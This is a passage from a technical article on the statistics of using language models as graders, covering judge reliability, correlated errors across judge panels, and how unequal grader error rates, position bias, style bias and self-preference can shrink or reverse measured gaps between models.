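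*Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) points out that repeated samples at one prompt measure only the randomness of text generation. To find out whether the marks depend on the prompt's wording, the evaluator has to vary the wording. This adds a variance term to the formula, which is divided by the number of wordings. That term can be large. When Anand replaced a generic rubric with MT-Bench's own template, a 1–10 scale and reference answers, the number of graders needed for a conventional level of reliability on the same questions fell from 18 to 3. A set of paraphrases can still leave a bias in place, for instance if none of them includes an instruction to check the facts.

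### Estimating the spread between graders

To estimate σ²(graders), the evaluator computes the pass rate from each of the k graders and takes the sample variance, which divides by k − 1. With one grader, the divisor is zero, so the variance can't be estimated. A single grader's pass rate of 60% is equally compatible with other graders giving 59% or 40%.

Three graders give only a poor estimate of how much pass rates vary between graders. If their pass rates have a standard deviation of 4 points, a 95% interval for the standard deviation in the population runs from about 2 to 25 points, assuming pass rates are normally distributed. An interval for the average over graders has to allow for this uncertainty, and with three graders the multiplier rises from 1.96 to 4.3. The interval then extends about 10 points to either side, compared with 3 for the Wilson interval on 1,000 items. Even this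 wider interval is for θ + b, the average pass rate in the population of graders, and not for θ.

The calculation also assumes that the graders are a random sample, which they almost never are. Evaluators choose from the models they can get, and nobody has defined the population. Anand shows how much the choice of population matters using a reliability coefficient, the share of the variance in scores that reflects differences between systems instead of measurement error. With one grader and unlimited items on MT-Bench, the coefficient could reach at most 0.60 if the population resembled all nine graders in the study, including one that was deliberately weak, and 0.80 if it resembled only the six current models. An evaluator can avoid the assumption by treating the chosen graders as the only ones of interest. The grader term then disappears, but the score still includes those graders' average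 bias.

In some designs, graders hardly differ. When Anand's graders compared two responses side by side, in both orders, the ceiling on the coefficient for one grader rose to 0.986, so additional graders could add little. Both orders were necessary because each system won 8.6 percentage points more often when its response came first. But the coefficient is calculated without human labels, so it would still be close to 1 if every grader preferred longer answers.

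### Graders that share their mistakes

A panel is most useful when its members make different mistakes. If several graders have the error rates of the running example and a model's true pass rate is 50%, the average of their marks is 60% no matter how many graders there are. A majority vote can do better if the graders err independently. Three of them would pass 97.2% of correct responses and 21.6% of incorrect ones, which reduces the bias from 10 points to 9.4. Nine would reduce it to 4.9. If the graders all accept the same incorrect responses, the vote does not reduce the bias.

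Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how far real panels are from independence. Nine models from seven families judged 1,000 pairs of sentences, deciding whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. The reference label was the majority choice of 100 human annotators. Kohli then computed φ, the average correlation between two graders' errors across items, and converted it into an effective number of votes:

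effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)·φ).

With k = 9 and φ = 0.391, the formula gives 2.18. As k grows, the result approaches 1/φ, or about 2.6, so more graders with the same correlation would add almost nothing. All nine graders were wrong on 5.1% of the items. If their errors had been independent, this would have happened on fewer than one item in 1,000. When all nine gave the same label, it matched the human majority 90.9% of the time.

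The panel's majority vote was right on 72.0% of items and its best member on 71.8%. On two similar datasets, the best member beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 points. Kohli sorted the items into three groups by how much the annotators disagreed and found that differences in item difficulty explained only a small part of the shortfall. Three groups are a crude measure of difficulty, though, and several of the graders are now old. The effective number of votes also measures only whether graders err on the same items. A panel can have uncorrelated errors and still be too lenient, as the example with independent graders shows.

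More recent graders show a similar pattern. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, compared three language models with Jev, a classifier that returns probabilities for the permitted answers and writes no explanation, on 5,003 pairs of a response and a criterion. On all seven sets of criteria with graded levels, the graders agreed with each other more than with the human labels. On Jev's most confident errors, the language models gave the same wrong answer 96.0% of the time, compared with 50.3% expected if errors were independent. More expensive models from the same vendors also made those errors.

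On six of the seven sets, Jev and all three language models also gave lower levels on average than the human raters. This looks like a b below zero, with all four graders erring in the same direction, so averaging their grades would not remove the error. Rao and Callison-Burch note that the raters may have followed conventions missing from the written rubrics. If so, the graders' shared error would come from the instructions, which every additional grader would also receive.

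Leniency is most damaging when a panel unanimously accepts a false claim. *JuryProbe* (2026) studies graders that work without reference material and miss the same planted factual errors. It proposes then checking the riskier acceptances against sources.

### Replication by a second provider's grader

Evaluators without human labels often repeat a comparison with a grader from another company and trust the result if it holds. Han and Kim (2026), in *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, tested this practice on 4,000 "battles" from Chatbot Arena, each a single user's vote between two systems' responses. The battles covered 33 pairs drawn from nine systems. Five models each judged every battle twice, with the order of the responses swapped, and a model's judgment counted as a tie if its two verdicts conflicted.

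Han and Kim preregistered the study, fixing the prompt, sample, hypotheses and analysis code before requesting any verdicts. They disclose two changes made after they had seen the results of the three Anthropic graders. They dropped a sixth grader, an open-weight model, because they did not open the hosting account it needed, and they changed how the majority vote handled ties and missing verdicts. None of the hypotheses involve the majority vote, but dropping the grader left only three low-cost models from different providers for the replication test.

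Han and Kim expected graders to disagree with voters on single battles but to rank the systems in nearly the same order. Agreement on single battles was low, as expected, but the rankings differed more than they had predicted. They compared rankings with Kendall's τ, which is 1 if two rankings put every pair in the same order and −1 if they reverse every pair. The median grader's τ was 0.67, below the threshold of 0.8 they had set in advance. The lowest grader, at 0.17, ordered 15 of the 36 pairs differently from the voters, and the highest, at 0.89, ordered 2 differently.

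The table also covers the 23 pairs of systems where human votes showed a statistically significant winner. A grader reaches a conclusion on a pair if its own verdicts also show a significant winner.

| Grader | τ with human ranking | Same verdict in three runs | Conclusions reached, of 23 | Conclusions matching the voters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.89 | 94.2% | 23 | 22 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.89 | 100% | 23 | 22 |
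| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.67 | 84.5% | 19 | 17 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.67 | 86.8% | 17 | 15 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.17 | 80.7% | 14 | 7 |

Luna gave the same verdict three times in most battles, but its significant conclusions were right only half the time. Checking its consistency between runs would not have revealed how often they were wrong.

Replicating a conclusion with a second grader raised accuracy. Among the three low-cost graders (Haiku, Luna and Flash-Lite), single-grader conclusions matched the voters 80% of the time on average, and conclusions shared by two graders matched 90% of the time. The gain came entirely from filtering out Luna's mistakes. When Luna was paired with either Haiku or Flash-Lite, the two reached the same conclusion on eight of the 23 comparisons and were right on seven, but the other 15 ended without a conclusion. Haiku and Flash-Lite were each right on 22 of the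 23 and made the same mistake, so pairing them left accuracy unchanged.

An evaluator without human votes could not tell these situations apart, because agreement between two graders looks the same in both. Replication is better for detecting a bad grader than for confirming a result, and here a single bad grader produced the entire effect. Luna also ran with its reasoning turned off, which may explain its poor performance.

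Collecting more verdicts did not make the weaker graders reliable. Haiku and Flash-Lite needed only 25 verdicts per pair to reliably pick the system that Arena users preferred on 22 of the 23 pairs. No sample size tested, up to 100 verdicts per pair, was enough for Luna on 16 pairs, Opus on 8 or Sonnet on 6. A majority vote of all five graders, with a τ of 0.78, did not beat the best single grader. All these figures measure agreement with users' preferences, which may differ from correctness.

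### Disagreement as a lower limit

If two graders give different pass-or-fail marks to the same response, one of them is wrong. Two graders that disagree on 10% of responses therefore have an average error rate of at least 5%, whatever the reference labels turn out to be. Pass rates have a similar limit. If one grader passes 60% of the responses and another passes 45%, at least one of them is 7.5 points or more from the true rate. For any number of graders,

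average squared bias = variance of the graders' pass rates + (their average bias)²,

where the variance has k in its denominator. The evaluator can compute the variance from the marks alone. Dubois and colleagues propose a regression model that estimates differences between graders, with their uncertainty, while allowing for properties of the responses such as length. The average bias needs reference labels, and it can be any size when the variance is zero. Two copies of the running example's grader that make identical mistakes would agree on every response, report 60% each, and be wrong about 20% of the responses.

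Evidence about how often real graders share mistakes depends on the quality of the reference label. In Han and Kim's data, the three low-cost graders all disagreed with the human vote on 15.8% of the battles in which none of them called a tie. If their disagreements had been independent, the figure would have been 3.5%. But each battle had only one user's vote. If users voted for the worse response in 20% of battles, three perfect graders would all disagree with the vote in those 20%, while independence would predict 0.8%.

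Han and Kim therefore do not present the 15.8% as evidence of error shared by the graders, and two of their later checks suggest that noisy votes account for much of it. When many votes were pooled for each pair of systems, the graders shared only one wrong conclusion. They also jointly disagreed with the voter less often when the voters had a clearer favourite.

The same caution applies to a larger panel. In September 2026, Arena, the company behind the voting site, published *Self-Preference of AI Judges*, an analysis mainly of how much more often models prefer their own responses than humans do. Han and Kim report that Arena had twelve models judge 1,460 English battles from 2026. When all twelve chose the same response, the human voter agreed only 60.6% of the time, not far above the 50% expected by chance. Some of the disagreement must come from idiosyncratic votes, and the graders themselves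 had written some of the responses.

Kohli's results are harder to explain this way, because the reference label was the majority choice of 100 annotators, and one person's odd choice could hardly affect it. Even so, roughly one in eleven of the panel's unanimous labels was wrong. Some of those labels may be for sentence pairs that split the annotators almost evenly, where it is debatable to call either label an error.

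## When grader error cancels between two models

Evaluators often care less about a model's exact pass rate than about whether it beats another model. Grader bias generally cancels in that comparison only if the grader's error rates are equal for the two models, so using the same grader for both is not enough. This cancellation is easy to confuse with a separate benefit of having both models answer the same items. *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (2026), which compares configurations of a system that looks up documents before answering, uses paired tests "so that any residual judge noise cancels". Pairing removes the effect of shared item difficulty from the standard error, but it does not make the grader's error rates equal.

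### What pairing removes

When models A and B answer the same n items, the analyst can subtract B's mark from A's on each item and average the differences. Miller gives the variance of the result:

Var(p̂_A − p̂_B) = [ Var(s_A) + Var(s_B) − 2·Cov(s_A, s_B) ] / n,

where s_A and s_B are the two models' marks on an item. The covariance is positive if the models tend to succeed on the same items. A test that happens to contain many hard items lowers both scores, and much of that bad luck disappears when one score is subtracted from the other. If the models had answered separate sets of items, the covariance term would be zero.

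When the two variances are equal, pairing reduces the variance of the difference by a fraction equal to the correlation between the marks. A correlation of 0.5 therefore halves it. (Miller's worked example reports a reduction of one third for this correlation, but his formula gives one half with the numbers he uses.)

Random grading mistakes make pairing less useful. Suppose A truly passes 50% of items and B 40%, with a correlation of 0.5 between their true results. If the grader in the running example makes its mistakes independently, the covariance between their marks is J², or 0.36, times that between their true results, and the correlation drops to about 0.18. On 1,000 items, the standard error of the difference is then 2.0 points, compared with 1.6 for a perfect grader and 2.2 for the flawed grader without pairing. Independent grader noise does not cancel in a paired test, because the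 noise in each model's marks adds to the variance of the difference. Only mistakes that affect both models' responses to an item in the same way cancel, such as failing both because of a misread question.

### From the true gap to the graded gap

The question of bias concerns p_A − p_B, the gap that would remain with unlimited items. Each model has its own version of the line p = J·θ + f, so the gap is

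p_A − p_B = (J_A·θ_A − J_B·θ_B) + (f_A − f_B).

Let Δ stand for a difference taken as A − B, and a bar for the average of the two models' values. The difference between the two products can be rewritten exactly as

J_A·θ_A − J_B·θ_B = J̄·Δθ + θ̄·ΔJ.

Since J = q1 − f, ΔJ equals Δq1 − Δf. Substituting this and collecting terms gives

p_A − p_B = J̄·Δθ + θ̄·Δq1 + (1 − θ̄)·Δf.

The term J̄·Δθ is the true gap scaled down by the average J. The term θ̄·Δq1 is the advantage A gains if the grader accepts its correct responses more readily than B's, and (1 − θ̄)·Δf is the corresponding advantage on incorrect responses. These two advantages are weighted by the average shares of correct and incorrect responses, respectively. Neither n nor the covariance appears in the formula, so pairing can narrow the interval around the graded gap but cannot move its centre towards the true gap.

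### When the error rates are equal

If the grader has the same q1 and the same f for both models, the last two terms vanish and only J·Δθ remains. Collot and colleagues describe such a grader as a "linear filter", which passes on the difference between two models at a reduced scale. In the running example, true pass rates of 50% and 40% become graded rates of 60% and 54%, so the grader overstates A by 10 points and B by 14. Only the offset f, which raises both scores by 30 points, cancels.

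As long as J is positive, the model with the higher true pass rate also has the higher graded one. If the true rates are equal, the graded rates are too, so a test for a difference between the models at the 5% level still gives a false positive 5% of the time. The same result applies to epidemiological studies that misclassify who was exposed to a risk. *Effects of Non-Differential Exposure Misclassification on False Conclusions in Hypothesis-Generating Studies* explains that in the simple case the rate of false positives should not change, but the study loses power, the probability of detecting a real effect.

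The loss of power can be large. With true rates of 50% and 45%, a correlation of 0.5 between true results and 1,000 items, 89% of tests using a perfect grader would show a significant difference, compared with about 33% using the grader in the running example. "No significant difference" is therefore weak evidence that two models are equally good when the grader's J is low.

The interval for the difference also estimates the smaller gap. For the models at 50% and 40%, a typical paired interval on 1,000 items runs from about 2 to 10 points, centred on 6. On 10,000 items it runs from 4.8 to 7.2, which excludes the true gap of 10. An evaluator can rely on this interval for the direction of the difference but not for its size.

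Detecting a gap that has shrunk to J times its true size takes roughly 1/J² times as many items, if the variance of the marks stays about the same. To detect the gap between 50% and 40% with 80% probability, an evaluator with a perfect grader would need about 385 items per model, ignoring any correlation between the two models' results. With J = 0.6, the evaluator would need about 1,065, or 2.8 times as many. If the true results have a correlation of 0.5, pairing reduces the two numbers to about 190 and 870. The evaluator then needs 4.5 times as many items with the flawed grader as with the perfect one, because the flawed grader's random mistakes remove much of the correlation that makes pairing useful.

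A clinical trial provides a check on the 1/J² rule. Lee, Kross and colleagues (2023), in *Assessment of Natural Language Processing of Electronic Health Records*, planned to use a language model to search the records of 2,512 patients for documented discussions about the goals of care. Compared with human readings for 159 of the patients, the model had a sensitivity of 82.5% and a specificity of 89.2% at the setting they considered, which gives a J of 0.72. With these errors, the smallest difference between the two groups that the trial could detect with 80% probability rose from 5.4 to 7.6 percentage points. Getting back to 5.4 would have taken about twice as many patients, close to the 1.9 times that 1/J² predicts. The calculation and the simulations that agreed with it both assume equal error rates in the two groups. The trial's organisers decided to have people check the passages that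 the model flagged.

An evaluator who knows J can recover the true gap by dividing the graded gap by J. But this also divides the standard error by J, so the number of items needed to detect the gap stays the same. Fiedler shows that uncertainty in an estimated J adds a term to the variance.

### When the error rates differ

Collot and colleagues assume that the grader has the same error rates for both models, and they list this as a limitation because graders may favour responses from related models. The assumption is more plausible for some comparisons than for others. In *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality*, GPT-5.1 both wrote and graded the answers, so a preference for its own style might help all configurations to a similar extent. But f could still differ if one configuration tends to leave out facts and another to invent plausible ones. There are more reasons for the rates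 to differ when the two models come from different companies.

Suppose the grader still accepts 90% of correct responses from both models, but B's incorrect responses are more convincing. A's true pass rate is 50% and B's is 40% in every row below.

| False-acceptance rate for A | False-acceptance rate for B | Graded rates, A and B | J̄·Δθ, in points | (1 − θ̄)·Δf, in points | Graded gap, in points |
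|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.30 | 60% and 54% | +6.0 | 0 | +6 |
| 0.30 | 0.40 | 60% and 60% | +5.5 | −5.5 | 0 |
| 0.30 | 0.45 | 60% and 63% | +5.25 | −8.25 | −3 |

With a false-acceptance rate of 0.40 for B, the models tie, and adding items will not separate them. At 0.45, B leads despite being the worse model. The grader passes 630 of 1,000 responses from B (360 of the 400 correct ones and 270 of the 600 incorrect ones), compared with 600 of 1,000 from A. On a small test, the three-point lead might look like chance. With about 4,100 items, or fewer if the marks are correlated, a standard statistical test would show B as significantly better 80% of the time.

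When two models are close in accuracy, a much smaller mismatch in the grader's error rates can erase the better model's lead. If the true rates are 50% for A and 48% for B, A's lead disappears when the grader's false-acceptance rate is 0.30 for A and 0.323 for B. Evaluators usually compare models of similar strength, so a difference of two or three points in the grader's error rates can determine which model scores higher.

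Unequal errors can also move the graded gap closer to the true gap. Fiedler had Mistral Large grade two small models on law questions. Gemma 3 12B had a true accuracy of 33.4% and Qwen 2.5 7B had 30.8%, a gap of 2.6 points. The grader scored them at 72.3% and 69.8%, a gap of 2.5 points. But J averaged only 0.16, so equal error rates would have shrunk the gap to about 0.4 points. The rest must have come from unequal leniency, chance or both. Fiedler calls the match a coincidence, and another grader, Gemma 4 31B, put Qwen ahead by 4.0 points.

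Grader error can fail to cancel even when J is the same for both models. Suppose the grader accepts 95% of A's correct responses and 35% of its incorrect ones, but 90% and 30% for B. J is 0.6 in both cases. If both models answer half the items correctly, A scores 65% and B scores 60%. More generally, when Δq1 and Δf both equal some amount d, the graded gap is J·Δθ + d. The grader distinguishes correct from incorrect responses equally well for both models, but its acceptance rate for A is higher by d on both kinds of response. Fiedler proposes ΔJ as a warning sign for comparisons that apply one set of estimated error rates to both models. He describes an interval for ΔJ that includes zero as necessary but not sufficient for using the same rates. An evaluator has to compare q1 and f separately, which requires reference labels for both models' responses.

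### Errors that vary from item to item

Bias can fail to cancel even when the grader treats the two models identically on every item. Suppose that half of a mathematics test consists of calculations, where the grader accepts 10% of wrong answers, and the other half of proofs, where it accepts 50%. It accepts 90% of correct answers to both. A is better at calculations and B is better at proofs:

| Items | True pass rate, A | True pass rate, B | False-acceptance rate | Graded rate, A | Graded rate, B |
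|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calculations | 70% | 30% | 0.10 | 66% | 34% |
| Proofs | 30% | 70% | 0.50 | 62% | 78% |
| All | 50% | 50% | – | 64% | 56% |

The models are equally good, but A's graded score is eight points higher because most of its wrong answers are proofs, and the grader often accepts wrong proofs. Averaged over each model's own mistakes, the false-acceptance rate is 0.38 for A and 0.22 for B. The decomposition of the graded gap uses these averages, so it gives the correct eight points. The averages differ even though the grader applies the same standard to both models, because the models make different kinds of mistakes.

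Writing J_i for the grader's J on item i, and Δθ_i for the difference in the models' probabilities of answering it correctly, the graded gap becomes

p_A − p_B = (average J_i)·Δθ + Cov(J_i, Δθ_i).

In the example, the average J_i is 0.6, Δθ is zero and the covariance is 0.08. The covariance favours the model that does better on the items the grader marks most reliably. If A is at least as likely as B to answer each item correctly, and no J_i is negative, B cannot score higher. This guarantee helps when one model is better on every item, but models of similar overall ability often do well on different items. J_i can also be negative when an item's answer key is wrong, so that the model with the right answer loses credit.

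A grader's own gaps in knowledge could produce this kind of error. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) used models to grade other models' answers on HELM, a collection of benchmarks. A grader marked a wrong answer as correct when it agreed with that answer, so a model that shared the grader's misconceptions could gain more than one that made other mistakes. This is the better reason to doubt that the bias cancels. Each grader also overstated the accuracy of models weaker than itself and understated that of stronger ones, but this pattern alone would not show unequal error rates, because a grader with the same error rates for every model produces it too. The paper recommends checking each pairing of model and grader against true answers.

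### Thresholds, margins and ratios

Equal error rates preserve the ranking of two models, but a decision may also depend on the scores themselves. The grader in the running example turns a true rate of about 42% into a graded 55%, so the hospital in the earlier example, which requires 55%, would approve any model with a true rate above about 42%. A requirement of 92% would exclude even a perfect model, because the grader passes only 90% of correct responses. Comparing A with B does not correct either score, because the offset f cancels only in the difference between them.

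Grader error also affects tests against a margin. An evaluator might agree to replace a model with a cheaper one if the cheaper one is no more than 5 points worse. With J = 0.6, a graded gap of 5 points corresponds to a true gap of 8.3, so the rule would allow a larger loss than the evaluator intended. A test of "no difference" is still valid because zero multiplied by J is zero, but a test against any other margin has to account for the shrinkage.

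Medical researchers have studied this problem in trials meant to show that a new treatment is not much worse than an existing one. In *Imprecision in tuberculosis infection outcomes*, Grint, White and colleagues (2026) simulated trials of a new tuberculosis vaccine against the established one. A trial approved the new vaccine if it could rule out an infection risk at least 1.25 times that of the old one. To measure false approvals, they set the new vaccine's true risk at exactly 1.25 times the old one's, so only about 2.5% of trials should have approved it. When the infection test had 95% sensitivity and specificity in both groups and the old vaccine's true infection risk was 2%, 96.8% of trials approved the new vaccine.

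False positives caused nearly all of the excess false approvals. True risks of 2% and 2.5% appeared as about 6.8% and 7.3%, which are much closer together in relative terms. The false approval rate was 2.2%, about what it should be, when specificity was perfect and sensitivity was 95%, but it was 97.8% when sensitivity was perfect and specificity was 95%. The problem was less severe where infection was common. At a true risk of 8%, with sensitivity and specificity both at 95%, 27.8% of trials approved the vaccine.

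Safety evaluations often report ratios of this kind, such as one model breaking a rule twice as often as another. Suppose that two models truly do so in 1% and 0.5% of responses. The grader detects 90% of violations and raises a false alarm on 2% of acceptable responses, so here q1 is 0.9 and f is 0.02, with a "pass" meaning a flagged violation. The graded rates are

0.9 × 1% + 0.02 × 99% = 2.88%

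0.9 × 0.5% + 0.02 × 99.5% = 2.44%.

The difference shrinks only slightly, from 0.5 to 0.44 percentage points, because J is 0.88. But the ratio falls from 2 to 1.18, because false alarms add almost the same amount to both rates. False alarms make up about 69% of the flags on the worse model and 82% of those on the better one.

Missed violations distort the ratio much less. If f were zero, the grader would multiply both rates by 0.9 and the ratio would stay at 2. *Addressing misclassification bias in vaccine effectiveness studies with an application to Covid-19* reports a similar result for simulated odds ratios, which compare the odds of infection in two groups. When the infection test had perfect specificity and the same imperfect sensitivity in both groups, the estimated odds ratios were only 1% to 3% too high. With a specificity of 99%, they were between 8% and 38% too high, which made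 the vaccine look less effective than it was.

The 1/J² rule also fails when violations are rare, because false alarms increase the variance of the marks. With a perfect grader, an evaluator would need about 4,700 responses per model to distinguish a rate of 1% from one of 0.5% with 80% probability. With this grader, the evaluator would need about 21,000, which is 4.5 times as many, although 1/J² is 1.3.

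### Scores from different versions of a grader

A developer may compare a new model's score with one its predecessor received months earlier from an older grader. The comparison then assumes equal error rates across the two graders as well as the two models. Suppose the old model truly passes 50% of items and the running example's grader gave it 60%. The developer has since switched to the stricter grader described earlier, with q1 = 0.8 and f = 0.1. If the new model truly passes 60% of items, the stricter grader will give it 52%, so a true improvement of ten points will appear as a decline of eight.

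The old and new scores may come from the same items, so the developer could still compute a paired difference with a narrow interval. Changing the prompt or rubric has the same effect as changing the grader, because q1 and f are properties of the whole grading procedure. The developer can remove this source of error by keeping the old model's responses and regrading them with the current grader. The remaining errors can then cancel under the same conditions as in any other comparison.

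### Numeric scores

Many graders give scores on a scale instead of a pass or fail. In the simplest case, the grader's average score is a linear function of the human score h, such as 3 + 0.6·h on a ten-point scale. Two models with human averages of 5 and 4 then receive grader averages of 6 and 5.4. The offset of 3 cancels from the difference, and the factor of 0.6 shrinks it from 1 point to 0.6, as f and J do for pass rates.

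If the offset applies to only one model, all of it ends up in the difference. *A Measure of the System Dependence of Automated Metrics* (von Däniken, Deriu and Cieliebak, 2024) makes this point about programs that score machine translations. In its example, two systems have the same average automatic score, but any given score corresponds to a human rating that is higher by a fixed amount for one of them. Humans would rate that system higher by that amount, but the automatic scores show a tie. In data from a 2023 translation competition, a score of 0.7 from a leading metric corresponded to an average human rating of −5.2 for the system that humans ranked first and −10.2 for the one they ranked last. The metric correlated well with human ratings of individual translations, but that correlation did not show whether a given score corresponded to the same human rating for every system.

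Even when the same conversion from human scores to grader scores applies to both models, the errors may not cancel if the conversion is curved. Suppose a grader compresses high scores, so that human scores of 2, 5 and 9 become 3, 6 and 8. Model A's responses all deserve a 5, while half of model B's deserve a 2 and half a 9. The human averages are 5 for A and 5.5 for B, but the grader's averages are 6 and 5.5. The grader never scores a worse response above a better one, yet it ranks the models in the wrong order because it scores B's best responses too low.

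### Head-to-head grading

Fiedler notes that the equation for graded pass rates also applies to win rates from head-to-head grading, with θ replaced by the share of items on which humans prefer model A. Sensitivity is then the probability that the grader picks A when humans do, and specificity is the probability that it picks B when humans do. A grader that favours neither model has equal sensitivity and specificity, so a true win rate of 50% stays at 50%. If a grader picks A in 80% of the cases where humans do, but B in only 70% of the cases where they do, a true win rate of 45% for A becomes a graded win rate of 52.5%.

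Evaluators can design a comparison to cancel position bias by having the grader judge each pair in both orders. Suppose A would win 60% of the time if the grader ignored position, but the grader strongly prefers the first response, so A wins 92% of the time when it comes first and 17% when it comes second. (These figures assume that position shifts the log-odds of a win by a fixed amount.) Averaging the two orders gives A 54%, so A still leads but by a smaller margin, much as equal error rates shrink the gap between two models' pass rates. *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* treats conflicting verdicts as ties, as Han and Kim did, and a strong position bias produces many ties under that rule.

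A preference for a certain style does not reverse when the responses change places. If the grader likes long answers and A writes longer ones, A benefits in both orders. Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?*, show why more comparisons cannot solve this. In their model, the log-odds that response a beats response b, when a comes first, are

(quality of a − quality of b) + c·(x_a − x_b) + κ,

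where x measures a feature such as elaboration, c is the grader's preference for that feature and κ is its preference for the first position. Changing the order of a pair changes the role of κ, which makes it possible to estimate. But adding any amount δ·x to the quality of every response and subtracting δ from c leaves all the probabilities the same. The verdicts therefore can't distinguish a grader with a bias towards elaborate answers from one that correctly finds them better. In 48 sets of verdicts from real graders, every value of c fitted the data equally well, and collecting 26 times as many comparisons did not change this.

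To measure the effect on rankings, Xu, Zeng and colleagues built sets of 30 answers from true and false statements, with five fully correct answers in each set. They padded some answers, chosen regardless of quality, with authoritative-sounding phrases that added no content. With Llama-3.1-8B as the grader, the top five ranked answers included on average only half of the five correct ones, and more comparisons did not help. Adjusting for elaboration raised that share to 82%. The adjustment assumes that elaboration is unrelated to quality, as it was in these sets. On two existing benchmarks where that assumption fit poorly, the adjustment made the results worse. The bias was much weaker in more capable graders, and Xu, Zeng and colleagues found it in the cheaper models but not in the leading ones.

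An evaluator can separate style from quality by showing the grader the same content at two levels of elaboration. Quality is the same in both versions, so a consistent preference for the elaborate one reveals c. This only works for features that the evaluator can change without changing the content. Length and formatting are fairly easy to vary this way, but a model's choice of examples or its line of argument is part of the content.

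## Measured cases in which grader error did not cancel

The law results in the previous section come from a larger study by Fiedler. He compared Google's Gemma 3 12B with Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 7B on MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of multiple-choice questions in many subjects. Each model wrote out its reasoning and chose an answer. Fiedler then removed the final answer letter and asked two graders, Mistral Large and Gemma 4 31B, whether the remaining reasoning led to the correct answer. The benchmark's answer key supplied the reference labels.

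### Two reversed comparisons

In biology, Gemma 3 answered 76.6% of the test questions correctly and Qwen 71.8%, but both graders put Qwen well ahead. In mathematics the models were practically equal, at 73.8% and 73.5%, and both graders again put Qwen ahead. The table gives Gemma 3's lead in percentage points, using the graders' uncorrected marks.

| Subject | Grader | True gap | Graded gap | 95% interval |
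|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | Mistral Large | +4.8 | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Biology | Gemma 4 31B | +4.8 | −11.5 | −16.5 to −6.3 |
| Mathematics | Mistral Large | +0.3 | −4.6 | −7.8 to −1.6 |
| Mathematics | Gemma 4 31B | +0.3 | −3.8 | −7.0 to −0.7 |

All four intervals exclude both zero and the true gap, even though the bootstrap kept the two models' answers to each question paired. The graders come from different companies, so an evaluator who checked one against the other would have thought the biology result was confirmed.

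Both graders accepted only 74.6% of Gemma 3's correct biology answers, while Mistral Large accepted 98.8% of Qwen's and Gemma 4 accepted 97.5% of Qwen's. The next table uses each model's rates to decompose the graded gap as in the previous section. The terms are in points and may not add up exactly because of rounding.

| Subject and grader | True gap after shrinkage | Effect of unequal sensitivity | Effect of unequal false acceptance | Sum | Measured gap |
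|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology, Mistral Large | +1.1 | −18.0 | +1.2 | −15.6 | −12.7 |
| Biology, Gemma 4 31B | +1.7 | −17.0 | +3.0 | −12.2 | −11.5 |
| Mathematics, Mistral Large | +0.1 | −4.4 | +1.6 | −2.7 | −4.6 |
| Mathematics, Gemma 4 31B | +0.2 | −3.0 | −0.3 | −3.1 | −3.8 |

The sums only roughly match the measured gaps because the error rates come from a random third of the questions and the gaps from the other two thirds. Unequal sensitivity still clearly accounts for the reversal in biology. The graders' especially low specificity for Gemma 3, which Fiedler highlights, worked against the reversal, because accepting more of the model's wrong answers raised its score.

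He does not investigate why the graders rejected so many of Gemma 3's correct answers. The prompt may partly explain this, since it told the graders to pass reasoning only if it was accurate and sufficient to reach the correct answer. A response that picks the right letter after thin or faulty reasoning counts as correct under the answer key, but a careful grader should fail it. If Gemma 3 wrote more responses like this in biology, some of the apparent grader error comes from a mismatch between the prompt and the reference label.

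In engineering, Mistral Large favoured the other model, Gemma 3. It put Gemma 3's lead at 9.3 points, with an interval from 5.6 to 12.8, when the true lead was 1.2. It accepted about 36% of Gemma 3's wrong answers and 20% of Qwen's. Checking for a difference in J would have missed the problem, because the interval included zero, but the interval for the difference in specificity excluded zero. Gemma 4 got the engineering gap exactly right, but only because it underrated both models by about 15 points. Mistral Large's errors favoured different models in biology and engineering, so an adjustment learned from the biology questions would have made its engineering result worse.

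### Translation systems with the same score

Machine translation provides an earlier demonstration, with an automatic metric in place of a language-model grader. As the previous section described, von Däniken and colleagues found that one score from the metric XCOMET corresponded to very different human ratings for different systems. They also propose a measure of how much this matters for a ranking. It starts by pooling all systems and fitting one rising curve that converts a metric score into an expected human rating. For each system, the expected deviation is

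ED = (average converted score) − (average human rating),

so a positive value means that the metric overrates the system. The system dependence of a metric is the largest ED minus the smallest.

The comparison covered 15 systems that translated Chinese into English, with experts rating 1,177 segments per system. Human averages ranged from −2.10 for the best system to −6.57 for the worst, on a scale that deducts points for errors. The metric underrated the best system by 0.82 points and overrated the worst by 2.00, giving a system dependence of 2.82, more than 60% of the range of human averages.

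Part of this figure would appear even if the metric treated every system identically. The grader in the running example has the same error rates for every model, but the share of its passes that are correct depends on how good the model is. If a model truly passes half its items, 75% of its graded passes are correct. If it truly passes 20%, only 43% are, because the grader has more wrong answers to accept. Using one pooled curve to convert grader scores into expected human ratings will therefore tend to underrate good systems and overrate bad ones. A large system dependence thus does not prove that the grader's error rates differ between systems.

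The changes in rank order are better evidence that grader error did not cancel. XCOMET ranked the system that human experts had placed last above three others, including one the experts had rated 1.1 points higher. Von Däniken and colleagues also measured the deviations between random splits of a single system's ratings and concluded that the differences between systems were systematic.

### A grader's own responses

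Self-preference, a grader's tendency to favour its own responses, makes the error rates unequal when the grader is one of the two models being compared. Early studies counted how often a grader chose its own response over another model's, which makes a grader look biased when its responses really are better. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) corrects for this by subtracting a "gold" judgment of quality from the grader's score for its own responses. A model that wins 50% of comparisons according to itself and 30% according to the gold judgments would have a self-preference of 20 percentage points.

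A grader that guesses at random would get the same result, since it would pick its own response half the time regardless of which response was better. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues, 2026) describes a control for this. The researchers selected items where the grader's own response was the worse of two, and measured the probability that the grader voted for it. They then replaced that response with another model's response that also lost to the same opponent. If the grader prefers its own work, it should vote for its own losing response more often than for the replacement.

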